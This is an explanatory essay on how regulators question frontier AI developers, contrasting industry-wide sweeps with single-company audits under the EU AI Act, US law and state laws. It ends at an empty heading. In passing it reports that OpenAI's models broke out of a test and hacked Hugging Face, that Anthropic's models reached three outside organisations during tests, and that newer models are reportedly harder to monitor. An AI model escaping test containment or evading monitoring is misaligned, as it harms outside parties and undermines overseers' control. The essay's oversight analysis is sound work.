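# Industry-wide information requests to frontier AI developers, compared with audits of single companies

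## What an industry-wide information request is and how it differs from an audit

An industry-wide information request is a set of questions that one regulator puts to many firms in the same period. Financial regulators call it a sweep. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, lists its sweeps on a page called *Sweep Letters and Updates*, which describes them as a way to look into known issues across several firms. The main alternative is a single-firm audit, which examines one company in depth with access to its staff, records or systems. A sweep generally covers more firms than an audit but yields less detail about each. Regulators now face this choice with the companies that build the most capable AI models, whose safety practices are mostly invisible from outside.

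### The companies and their practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw the line at models no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a company can drop out of the group simply by standing still. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong to it, and so, on most counts, does DeepSeek in China. Building such systems costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which keeps the group small. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten, and the European Commission writes of "a handful of companies" behind the models that it classes as carrying systemic risk. With the Chinese developers the total comes to perhaps a dozen. (The Commission's first requests under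 the EU's AI Act went to more than 30 companies, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), but the Act also covers general-purpose models below the systemic-risk class.)

What would a regulator want to know about them? Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued early on that regulators needed visibility into frontier development. They proposed that developers should at least test models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts scrutinise them, and keep watching after release. The list of interest today runs to about six practices:

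- Capability testing, meaning checks on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, say, or break into a network. A developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, and what it will do if it finds them, is its safety framework.
- Security of the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights has the model and can try to strip out its safeguards.
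- Outside evaluation: who tests the model besides its maker, with how much access and for how long.
- Monitoring of use, so that the company notices customers who turn the model to crime.
- Incident handling: what counts as an incident, who hears about it, and how fast.
- Use of models inside the company, which can start well before release.

Someone who tests only the public product learns something about capabilities but very little about other sources of risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. Ball and Ramakrishnan add risks unrelated to a model's properties, such as careless handling of algorithmic secrets or an insider who sabotages safety-critical systems. To learn about these risks, a regulator has to ask the company or inspect it.

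### A scale of depth

There are several ways of asking and several ways of going in. They differ mainly in how much the regulator still takes on trust.

| Method | What the regulator gets | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Written questionnaire | Answers that the firm composes for the purpose | Nearly everything |
| Document request | Policies, test reports and minutes, which the firm picks or the regulator names | That the set is complete and that staff do what the documents say |
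| Examination sweep | Its own staff's tests of records or practices at each firm, usually on one topic | Whatever lies off the topic |
| Full examination of one firm | Weeks or months with records, staff and systems | Areas that the examiners did not sample, and every other firm |
| Embedded assessor | The reports of an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access close to an employee's | The assessor's independence, and whatever colleagues manage to hide |

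A questionnaire sweep relies on firms' written answers and the documents they choose or are told to send. In an examination sweep, the regulator's own staff test records or practices at each firm. The important dividing line on the scale falls between the two, because validation starts with examinations. Validation means checking an answer against evidence the firm did not write for the purpose, such as logs, transactions or tests. Bank supervisors also make this distinction. According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, which describes how the US central bank oversees the largest banks, findings and ratings generally come from examinations and not from monitoring, however much monitoring the staff do.

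In practice, sweeps often combine information requests with audits. The SEC (2012), the American securities regulator, explains that its staff sometimes request records from a sample of firms and then visit only some of them. If a sweep found no problem at a firm, that may mean examiners visited and found nothing, or only that the records the firm sent in looked in order.

How many companies to examine and how closely to examine them are also separate choices, though arguments about sweeps and audits tend to conflate them. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) distinguishes "Examinations (one firm)" from "Horizontals (more than one firm)" and takes both through the same phases of preparation, execution, conclusion and follow-up. A regulator with enough staff could examine every frontier developer as closely as it would examine one. When a sweep misses something that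 an audit would have caught, it is usually because the sweep was shallow, and regulators make sweeps shallow because examining a dozen companies in depth is expensive.

Audits are not always thorough, either. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks running their own tests on a model but take the company's statements about itself largely at face value, and they cannot detect gaps between documentation and practice. Such an audit may reveal little more than a good document request would about whether a company follows its own release procedure. The second level takes months. Auditors interview staff in several departments, read decision records and rerun a sample of the company's tests, which is enough to catch cherry-picked results but probably not a determined fraud. An embedded assessor comes closest to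 the third level, with a multi-year engagement and authority to examine any area of concern.

Examining a company in more depth can make the examiners less independent of it. Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, describe how the New York Fed kept supervisory teams in offices inside the banks they oversaw. The teams spent roughly 90 per cent of their hours on site in the decade before 2014 and about 55 per cent in 2014. By then the New York Fed was moving them back to its own building, partly because remote access to the banks' systems had improved and partly to make the analysts more independent.

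### The steps of a sweep, and where each can fail

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether developers test a new model for dangerous capabilities before their own staff start to use it. The regulator first chooses which companies to ask. A threshold of computing power is easy to apply, and the AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations in training. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen below the higher threshold in a 2024 Californian bill. A threshold could therefore miss a company that reached the frontier with small models.

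Firms can interpret the same question in an information request differently. If asked "Do you test models before internal use?", every firm might honestly say yes, but one might mean a two-hour automated check and another a month of testing by specialists. They might also disagree about whether internal use begins when the first engineer logs in or when the whole company gets access.

The regulator then collects the answers. The request is compulsory if the law penalises a firm for not answering. Otherwise, the firm can decline or answer only the parts that suit it. The European Commission's *Article 91* page explains that a request under the AI Act must specify its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. Even when the request is compulsory, a lawyer who has never seen a test run may draft the reply.

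A regulator short of staff will be most tempted to skip the checking. Here, that would mean pulling the test logs for the last model at every company and comparing their dates with the first internal log-ins, using staff who can read both. As an indication of capacity in Europe, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people at the Office worked on AI safety in all its forms shortly before its enforcement powers began.

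The regulator then aggregates the responses. A result such as "Ten of twelve developers test before internal use" counts a two-hour check the same as a month of expert work. After aggregating, the regulator publishes. For certain sweeps, FINRA publishes a summary of what it asked and later an overview of its findings, sometimes with good practices it observed, so that firms outside the sweep can learn from it. The summary of questions also shows every firm what to prepare for next time.

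Follow-up can be enforcement, informal action, guidance or new rules, though FINRA says some sweeps lead to no action. The SEC warns firms that a letter closing an examination without findings is not a "clean bill of health", but a firm that hears nothing may take the silence as approval. Findings about AI developers can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and the way people use it keep changing.

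### Why a dozen developers differ from thousands of brokers

Most experience with sweeps comes from finance, which has many firms. The SEC's *Compliance Inspections and Examinations* reports examinations of 642 broker-dealers and 1,556 investment advisers in 2003 alone. A sweep in such an industry deliberately reaches only a small fraction of firms, because FINRA wants to spare most firms the burden.

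The price is sampling error. Let N be the number of firms in the industry, n the number the regulator asks, and p the true share with some fault. If the regulator picks firms at random, the standard error of its estimate is

√[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ].

With invented but plausible figures of 3,000 brokers, 60 recipients and a true share of 30 per cent, this comes to about 6 percentage points. The regulator could easily report anything from 19 to 41 per cent. (FINRA does not in fact pick at random. It looks at complaints, regulatory history and earlier findings, so its sweeps probably turn up more trouble than the industry average.)

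With a dozen frontier developers, the regulator can ask them all, so n equals N and the sampling error is zero. The remaining error is in the answers. Suppose that four of the twelve firms have the fault and that the questionnaire has a sensitivity of one half, meaning that it has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the fault in a firm that has it. On average the regulator finds two of the four and reports a rate of 17 per cent when the true rate is 33. If the firms' answers are independent, it finds all four only one time in sixteen. Brokers slant their answers too, so a broker sweep has both kinds of error, but the regulator can reduce the sampling error by writing to more firms. The AI regulator has already written to every firm, so it can reduce its error only by asking better questions or checking more of the answers.

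AI developers' answers are also harder to check, because AI regulators mostly lack the system of records and examinations that supports a broker sweep. American law requires brokers to keep prescribed records and produce them to the SEC, so regulators can ask about a document that every firm has. FINRA examines each broker at least once every four years, and the riskiest at least annually, so its sweep letters usually go to firms it already knows. Odd answers are also easier to spot among many firms. The SEC's staff build statistical models to pick out firms with anomalous characteristics, but among twelve developers with different products and methods, it's hard to say what a normal answer looks like.

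The better precedent is probably the supervision of very large banks. The Federal Reserve's strictest programme covers only American banks considered systemically important worldwide, as LexBlog notes, and Moore & Van Allen's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar* (2026) puts their number at eight. The Federal Reserve gives each of these banks a dedicated team and also runs horizontal reviews across them. With so few banks to compare, its staff can also compare answers within a single bank. Eisenbach and colleagues report that staff often ask several people at one bank the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem. This works for a company of any size, but it requires speaking with more than one employee, in person or at least by phone.

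The small number of developers also makes it hard to publish results without revealing which firms they describe. Suppose a regulator reports that two unnamed developers let no outsider test their models before release. Developers often mention outside testing in the system cards they publish with new models, so a reader can rule out those that do and be left with a short list. Rival developers can narrow the list further because each knows its own answer. Leaving out names also gives no anonymity when a finding applies to every firm. In 2011, when SEC staff published their first annual report on the ten registered credit rating agencies, they noted concerns at all ten. A regulator that has promised confidentiality to a dozen developers may have to make its findings so vague that readers can't tell good practice from bad, and a developer that expects to be identified has more reason to make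 its answers look good.

### Comparability, gaming and burden

Comparability is one of three tests for judging these methods. It is the degree to which two companies' answers measure the same thing, so that a regulator can use them to learn which company does better in practice. Industry-wide requests should do well on this test because every company gets the same questions, but the example of internal testing shows that identical wording does little to guarantee comparable answers. Even a thorough audit of a single company doesn't show whether it is ahead of its rivals or behind them. Auditors who apply the same procedures at several companies can make that comparison, and Brundage and colleagues count this among the reasons to have such auditors.

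Gaming means shaping answers or conduct to look good on the questions asked, without making the improvement the questions are meant to measure. For example, a developer that expects a question about testing before internal use can add a brief test and truthfully say yes, yet be no safer. Companies can game audits too, especially short ones that they have weeks to prepare for.

Burden is the work a method requires of the firms and the regulator, and it has to be weighed against the value of the information gained. Answering a questionnaire takes a company less work than months of auditing. FINRA limits the burden by involving only a few firms at a time, but that doesn't work for a full sweep of an industry as small as frontier AI. Every full sweep goes to the same dozen companies, and they answer again when a second government sends its own version.

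## Who can compel an answer, and the European Union's first requests

Whether a company has to answer a request depends on the law behind it. If the request is voluntary, the regulator can't tell whether a blank answer means that the company lacks a practice or that its lawyers preferred not to disclose it. Financial regulators rarely have this problem. For example, FINRA's Rule 8210 requires member firms to hand over information, and a firm that refuses can lose its membership.

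The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, the companies that develop them and put them on the market. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then, its AI Office relied on cooperation. In March 2026, an official complained that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026). The larger providers hesitated to share even a summary of their training data that the Act already required.

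A duty to answer addresses the problem of unanswered questions, but it doesn't make the answers true. Suppose telling the truth would cost a company C, perhaps by delaying a launch, and a false answer brings a fine F with probability p. Legislators set F, and p depends on how the answers are validated. A company that cared only about money would lie whenever pF < C. The AI Act caps the fine for a large company at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks at most €300 million. If the regulator catches one false answer in twenty, the expected fine is at most €15 million, which a company might well accept to avoid a month's delay. If the regulator catches half, the maximum expected fine rises to €150 million. Real companies also worry about their reputation and about employees who might reveal the lie.

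### Articles 91, 92 and 101 of the AI Act

The Commission usually talks to a provider before sending it a request for information. Article 91 allows but doesn't require the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" first. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter, notes that the Office has called its "technical compliance dialogues" the preferred first tool and expected them to continue, perhaps more intensely, after August 2026. Officials can follow up a vague reply on the spot, but the talks take a different course with each company, so they are hard to compare.

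If talking isn't enough, the Commission can formally request the documentation that the Act makes providers draw up, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. The second category is broad, but every question has to connect to a duty in the Act, so the Commission couldn't use Article 91 just to survey good practice. Under the text that the Commission publishes, the request must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission sets the deadline for each request individually. Lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible for it.

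The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with revenue of €20 million could in principle be fined three-quarters of that revenue, although fines have to be proportionate. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request or for giving a bad answer, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

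"Incomplete" is probably the most useful word in Article 101 for a sweep, because it means that a company can't safely report only the facts that flatter it. But whether a reply is incomplete depends on the question. If the Commission asks whether a company tests models before internal use, "yes" is a complete answer. If it asks for the date, length and staffing of every such test on the last three models, a company that leaves out a test risks a fine.

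If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives a second ground for evaluation, the investigation of systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The implementing rules extend this to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't study the tests and prepare for the next round.

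In principle, this is close to the access an embedded assessor has, but it covers only the model, not the company. An evaluator with the weights can measure how readily a model helps with a cyberattack, but can't tell from them whether managers overruled the safety team or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. To find that out, the Commission has to request documents under Article 91. It may also lack the people to evaluate models often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and the pool of outsiders qualified to evaluate frontier models as even smaller.

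### Simple requests and the Digital Omnibus

The letters of August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The phrase has a settled meaning in EU competition law. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be false. If it declines, the Commission can adopt a formal decision ordering it to reply, and can fine it if it does not comply.

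Article 91 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider to "supply the information requested", and Article 101 penalises failure to comply without mentioning a second request. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, built around an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, reports that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can issue a new one. The company risks a fine if it ignores the new request too. Perhaps the Commission has chosen to give companies a second chance that the Act doesn't require.

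The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, wrote the distinction between simple requests and decisions into the AI Act, but only for AI systems, not for models. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the AI Office the only supervisor of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of systems within very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. ChatGPT and Claude seem to fall into the first group. Under the new Article 75a, the Office can seek information about such systems by simple request or by decision, and the choice affects what a company can do without being penalized.

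| Instrument | The company doesn't reply | It leaves something out | It answers falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 request, for models | Fine possible, perhaps only after a second request | Fine possible | Fine possible |
| Article 75a simple request, for systems | No penalty | No penalty, unless the gap makes the answer misleading | Fine possible |
| Article 75a decision, for systems | Breach of a binding decision | Fine possible | Fine possible |

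Article 75a also lets officials inspect a company's premises, where they can examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company obstructs them. They have no such power for models, so the AI Office could question an engineer on site about a chatbot but not, strictly, about the risk assessment of the model behind it. In practice, the same staff and records will often be relevant to both. The Act lets the Office use what it collects only for "the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the rules on models. The Office might therefore be able to use the material for either, though a company would surely contest that. Officials also cannot enter premises outside the EU, and most frontier developers do their research in the United States, Britain or China.

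The other new articles deal with the outcome of an investigation. Article 75b lets the Office make a company's commitments binding, and reopen the case if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. Article 75c covers decisions of non-compliance, fines and periodic penalties, and Article 75d covers rights of defence. In October 2026 the Commission published draft rules to put the last two articles into practice. The rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

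### The requests of 24 August 2026

Lawfare's article had raised the question of whether the AI Office would use Article 91 routinely or only in exceptional cases. The Office used it within about three weeks, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that it did not name. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had said that its models gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

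Virkkunen told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know about security and safety:

- How developers protect their models against theft by people or by AI, including the physical protection of infrastructure.
- How much access they give to outside evaluators.
- What they do with safety recommendations that come from outside the company.
- How they monitor the use of a model once the public has it.

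The third question is the most unusual. Most companies can produce a written procedure on request, but a company that has to say how it responded to outside criticism must either point to a change or explain why it made none.

Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 of the Act, which requires them to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Virkkunen's topics probably overlap with these extra questions, but the public accounts are too thin to match one to the other or to establish how detailed the questions were. In Mätzler's view, the letters showed that the Office now expects providers to have their basic paperwork ready. This means they should have checked whether their models meet the Act's criteria, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative,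 and either signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or found another way to meet its requirements.

Other questions concerned copyright. Providers must publish a summary of their training data, and many had published little or nothing. Virkkunen said the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the official form or had not answered its informal questions.

Published accounts disagree about how many companies had to answer the security questions. Euractiv applies the figure of more than 30 companies only to the copyright requests, while Borak reports a spokesman applying it to safety, security and training together. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an AFP story carried by The Star, also gives a figure of more than 30 and says the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Most likely, more than 30 companies received requests in total,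 and only some of them got the full security questions. This fits Mätzler's account, in which only the systemic-risk providers got the extra part, and Virkkunen's remark that "certain" developers of the most advanced models had received requests. The Commission has not published the size of that smaller group. Since it has described the developers of systemic-risk models as a handful, and left some of them out, the number could easily be below ten, so it would be a mistake to cite the August requests as a review of 30 companies' safety practices.

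Virkkunen left some companies out because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them in recent months. This makes sense for enforcing the Act, since there's little point in making a company write down what it has just explained, but it seriously weakens comparisons between companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight companies build systemic-risk models, the Office writes to five of them, and two of those five protect their weights badly. That is 40 per cent of the recipients, but the share among all eight could be anything from 25 per cent, if the other three are sound, to 63 per cent, if none of them is. The Office can't assume that the missing three resemble the rest. They may be better than average, because companies with good practices are more willing to talk, or worse, because worried officials sought them out.

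The AI Office knows more than an outsider would because it has notes from the dialogues. But the notes record answers to different questions, given at different times and mostly before the Commission could fine anyone for misleading it. A company's description of its security in a meeting in May is therefore not directly comparable to another company's signed written reply in September. The Commission could make the answers much more comparable by sending the same questions to the companies it left out and letting them refer to documents it already holds.

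The copyright requests have a different bias. The Commission chose companies that had failed to publish or to reply, so a high rate of poor answers among them would be weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

### The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By October the Commission was concentrating on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had told it about the summer's incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to officials quoted by Euronext. They had also voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

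Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk was writing in late November, and it isn't clear whether all of these questions were in the October letters or some came later. They are more specific than the August questions as Virkkunen described them. A company can describe its security at length in general terms, but the number of incidents it reports can be checked against its logs.

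The companies had disclosed the incidents before the August sweep's letters went out, so the sweep did not uncover them. Its answers may help the Commission judge whether OpenAI and Anthropic were unusually careless or just more open than other developers, but only if it asks the others how many incidents they have had.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both escapes happened during tests. But people familiar with the Commission's plans say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Much may depend on whether the models were already on the market. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions",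 but the Act defines this as deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose, which is hard to apply to an accidental break-in.

This dispute affects every future industry-wide request in Europe, because the Commission can ask only for what it needs to assess compliance. If the Act doesn't cover internal testing, any developer can decline questions about the weeks or months when only its staff have access to a new model.

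On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, which implies that it had not yet used Article 92 to evaluate either company's models. The implementing rules let the Commission request information and evaluate models before it opens a case, so formal proceedings would add little to its investigative powers, but they would allow it to move towards a fine.

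The accused company also has a right to see the evidence. Under confidentiality terms, its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally read the documents in the Commission's file, including those that other parties supplied. A developer that answers a sweep frankly therefore can't entirely rule out that a rival's lawyers will one day read its answers. The terms forbid them to pass the answers on, but some companies may still write more guardedly.

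Some of the Commission's supporters want it to check more of what it receives. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

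### The American limit of ten

The nearest American equivalent to Article 91 is section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It allows the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law, to order companies to answer written questions about their organisation, conduct, practices and management. The FTC doesn't have to connect each question to a legal duty. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court was willing to uphold such an order even if the only reason for it was "official curiosity". The FTC could therefore probably ask developers about internal testing even if no statute regulates it, and so avoid the dispute the European Commission now faces.

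The Act punishes false answers more severely than missing ones. A company that still hasn't filed its answers 30 days after a notice of default owes a few hundred dollars a day, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. The FTC has to go to court to get an answer from a company determined not to give one. Wilfully making a false statement, however, is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

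The Paperwork Reduction Act is the main constraint on industry-wide requests in the United States. It applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more parties. The agency must first publish its plan and take comments for 60 days, then submit the plan to the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, and allow another 30 days for comments. Clearance takes at least three months and often more than six, unless the Office grants an emergency exception. If an agency skips the procedure, it can't penalise anyone for refusing to answer.

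The FTC has usually stayed below the limit. It sent orders to five companies in January 2024 for a study of AI partnerships, and to seven in September 2025 for a study of companion chatbots. With a dozen frontier developers, an agency that wants to avoid clearance has to leave out at least three. That brings back the sampling error that a full sweep was supposed to remove. If four of the twelve have some fault and the agency picks nine at random, the chance that its nine include all four is

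C(8,5) / C(12,9) = 56/220 ≈ 25 per cent.

On average, one of the four is not questioned. A sensible agency would question the nine largest companies rather than choose at random, but then it would miss faults at small developers.

Leaving some companies out may not avoid the need for clearance, because the implementing regulations presume that a request to all or a substantial majority of an industry involves ten or more parties, whatever the real number. An agency that wrote to eight of nine American frontier developers would have to rebut that presumption or ask for clearance. It could instead vary the questions from company to company, since the limit applies to identical questions, but the answers would then lose the comparability that justified a sweep.

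The Paperwork Reduction Act exempts investigations of specific companies. An American agency can therefore demand far more information from one developer, and sooner, than it can from twelve. This pushes agencies towards single-company inquiries. The European Commission wrote to more than 30 companies three weeks after its powers began, which an American agency could hardly have done.

Britain has relied more on voluntary cooperation. In 2023, its competition authority reviewed foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products rely, under a general duty to keep markets under review. That duty does not include the power to compel answers, which a formal market study would have given the authority. Before that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked companies for their safety policies, and this request was also voluntary.

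### Reporting duties in the United States

The US federal government briefly compelled frontier developers to report on safety. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Department of Commerce to require information from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, the most powerful models. According to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a legal memorandum written while the duty was in force, companies had to report on training and its security, on who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Department had begun collecting reports by late January 2024 but had not published details of its requirements when the memorandum appeared.

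The order appears to have rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The Department had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. A standing duty to report was new, and Republican officials and some industry groups questioned its legality. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question and before the Department had completed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. A later president could revive the duty, but only while Congress keeps the underlying powers in force, and the 2019 renewal of the Act ran only to September 2025.

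State law has filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it.

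SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their models, where the reach of the European rules is in dispute. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. This resembles a recurring industry-wide information request, although each company decides how to assess the risk and what to put in the summary. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum is about 300 times that. The law mainly requires developers to publish and report, and doesn't set up a regulator that sends them all the same follow-up questions.

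New York may come closer to that. Its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report every year. The department supervises banks and insurers and has long examined companies on site, but it is not yet clear whether the new office will treat AI developers the same way.

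Both laws face opposition in Washington. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them. The bill in Congress that would give a regulator the most information is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over material such as code and model weights on request. Developers that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where, as Uuk notes, Democrats have won both chambers, partly because of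 voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

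## Writing questions whose answers can be compared

Even when the law requires companies to answer truthfully, their answers to the same question may describe different things. Suppose a regulator asks every frontier developer, "Do you give outside evaluators access before release?" Firm A, an invented company, gave one outside group four days with its flagship model, through the ordinary customer interface and with the safety filters on. The group needed A's permission to publish anything. Firm B gave outsiders two to three weeks with most of its models and let them switch off the filters and publish their findings. Both firms can answer "yes" without risking a fine.

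To get comparable answers, a regulator has to limit the choices left to whoever drafts the reply. It has to define the unit it is asking about, set a reference date, state a denominator, include closed fields alongside the free text, and ask for evidence with the answer.

### Units, dates and denominators

The unit is what the regulator counts: companies, models or versions of a model. If a question doesn't specify the unit, a comparison between companies can be reversed. Suppose that in six months company A releases five models and outsiders test one of them, while company B releases four and outsiders test three. Counted by model, outsiders tested 20 per cent of A's releases and 75 per cent of B's. But A markets its five models as two families, so it could accurately report that outsiders tested a model from one of the two, or 50 per cent. If B counts every minor update as a version, it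 could just as accurately report that outsiders tested three of its twelve versions, or 25 per cent.

Asking about "your most capable model" has a similar problem. In early December 2026, Anthropic's strongest released model was Claude Fable 5.2, but the company was already using a stronger one internally, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 about figures Anthropic had just published. On Anthropic's own capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the released model scores 179.4 and the internal one 186.3. A developer in that position could truthfully describe the safeguards on either model, so the regulator has to specify whether the question covers models that only employees can use.

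Selecting models by training compute can also leave out frontier models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations. A form with the same threshold would not cover them.

The reference date matters because models change quickly. 机器之心 gives index scores of 169.9 for Fable 5 in June, 174.6 for Fable 5.1 in August and 177.4 for Opus 5.5 in September. If one company describes its current model in June and another in September, part of any difference between them is three months of progress. Questions about practices should usually cover a period rather than a single date, since a company can arrange to look good on one day more easily than over six months.

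Incident counts can't be compared without a denominator. If one company finds ten incidents in a million monitored sessions and another finds two in 10,000, their rates are 10 and 200 per million. A company that monitors nothing will report no incidents. The form therefore has to request the numbers of total sessions, monitored sessions and incidents, and it has to define an incident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report "near misses" as well as actual harm. If one company counts near misses and another doesn't, the first will look more dangerous because it disclosed more.

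Closed fields take a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. The list should have separate options for "no", "not applicable" and "don't know", because a blank could mean any of them. Free text is still necessary because a regulator can only write fixed options for practices it already knows about. Requiring a lawyer to attach evidence, such as an access log, makes them find out whether it exists, but someone still has to check the evidence to validate the answer.

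### The evaluator question, rewritten

The question about outside evaluators could be improved by asking developers for the following information about every model they released to customers between 1 January and 30 June 2026. The answers shown are those of the two invented firms.

| Field | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in the period | 5 | 4 |
| Models that outsiders tested before release | 1 | 3 |
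| Days of access to the final version, for each tested model | 4 | 21, 21, 14 |
| Type of access | Customer interface, filters on | Filters off, model's reasoning visible |
| Who decides what the evaluators publish | The firm | The evaluators, except for security details |
| Problems that evaluators reported | 3 | 11 |
| Changes made as a result | None | Two safeguards strengthened, one release delayed by nine days |
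| Evidence | Contract | Contracts, access logs, evaluators' reports |

A regulator can now tell the two firms apart by calculating that outsiders had 0.8 days of access per released model at A (4 ÷ 5) and 14 days at B (56 ÷ 4).

The words "final version" are needed because evaluators sometimes get an earlier one, and a company can keep training the model after they finish. The number of problems reported is needed because "no changes" could mean that the evaluators found nothing or that the company ignored their findings. B's eleven problems don't show that its models are worse than A's, since B's evaluators had more time and fewer restrictions.

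Even this version leaves gaps. If A's evaluator sent ten people for four days and B's sent two people for 21 days, the two evaluations took nearly the same amount of work, at 40 and 42 person-days. The regulator could add a field for the number of people, and another for their expertise, but the form can't cover everything. It would be easier to send the same form to the evaluators, who know how many days they had and what they could switch off. The regulator could then look into any differences between their answers and the developer's.

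The European Commission's questions of August 2026 covered similar topics, but their exact wording isn't public, so it is hard to say how comparable the answers will be.

### The British request of 2023 and the OECD framework

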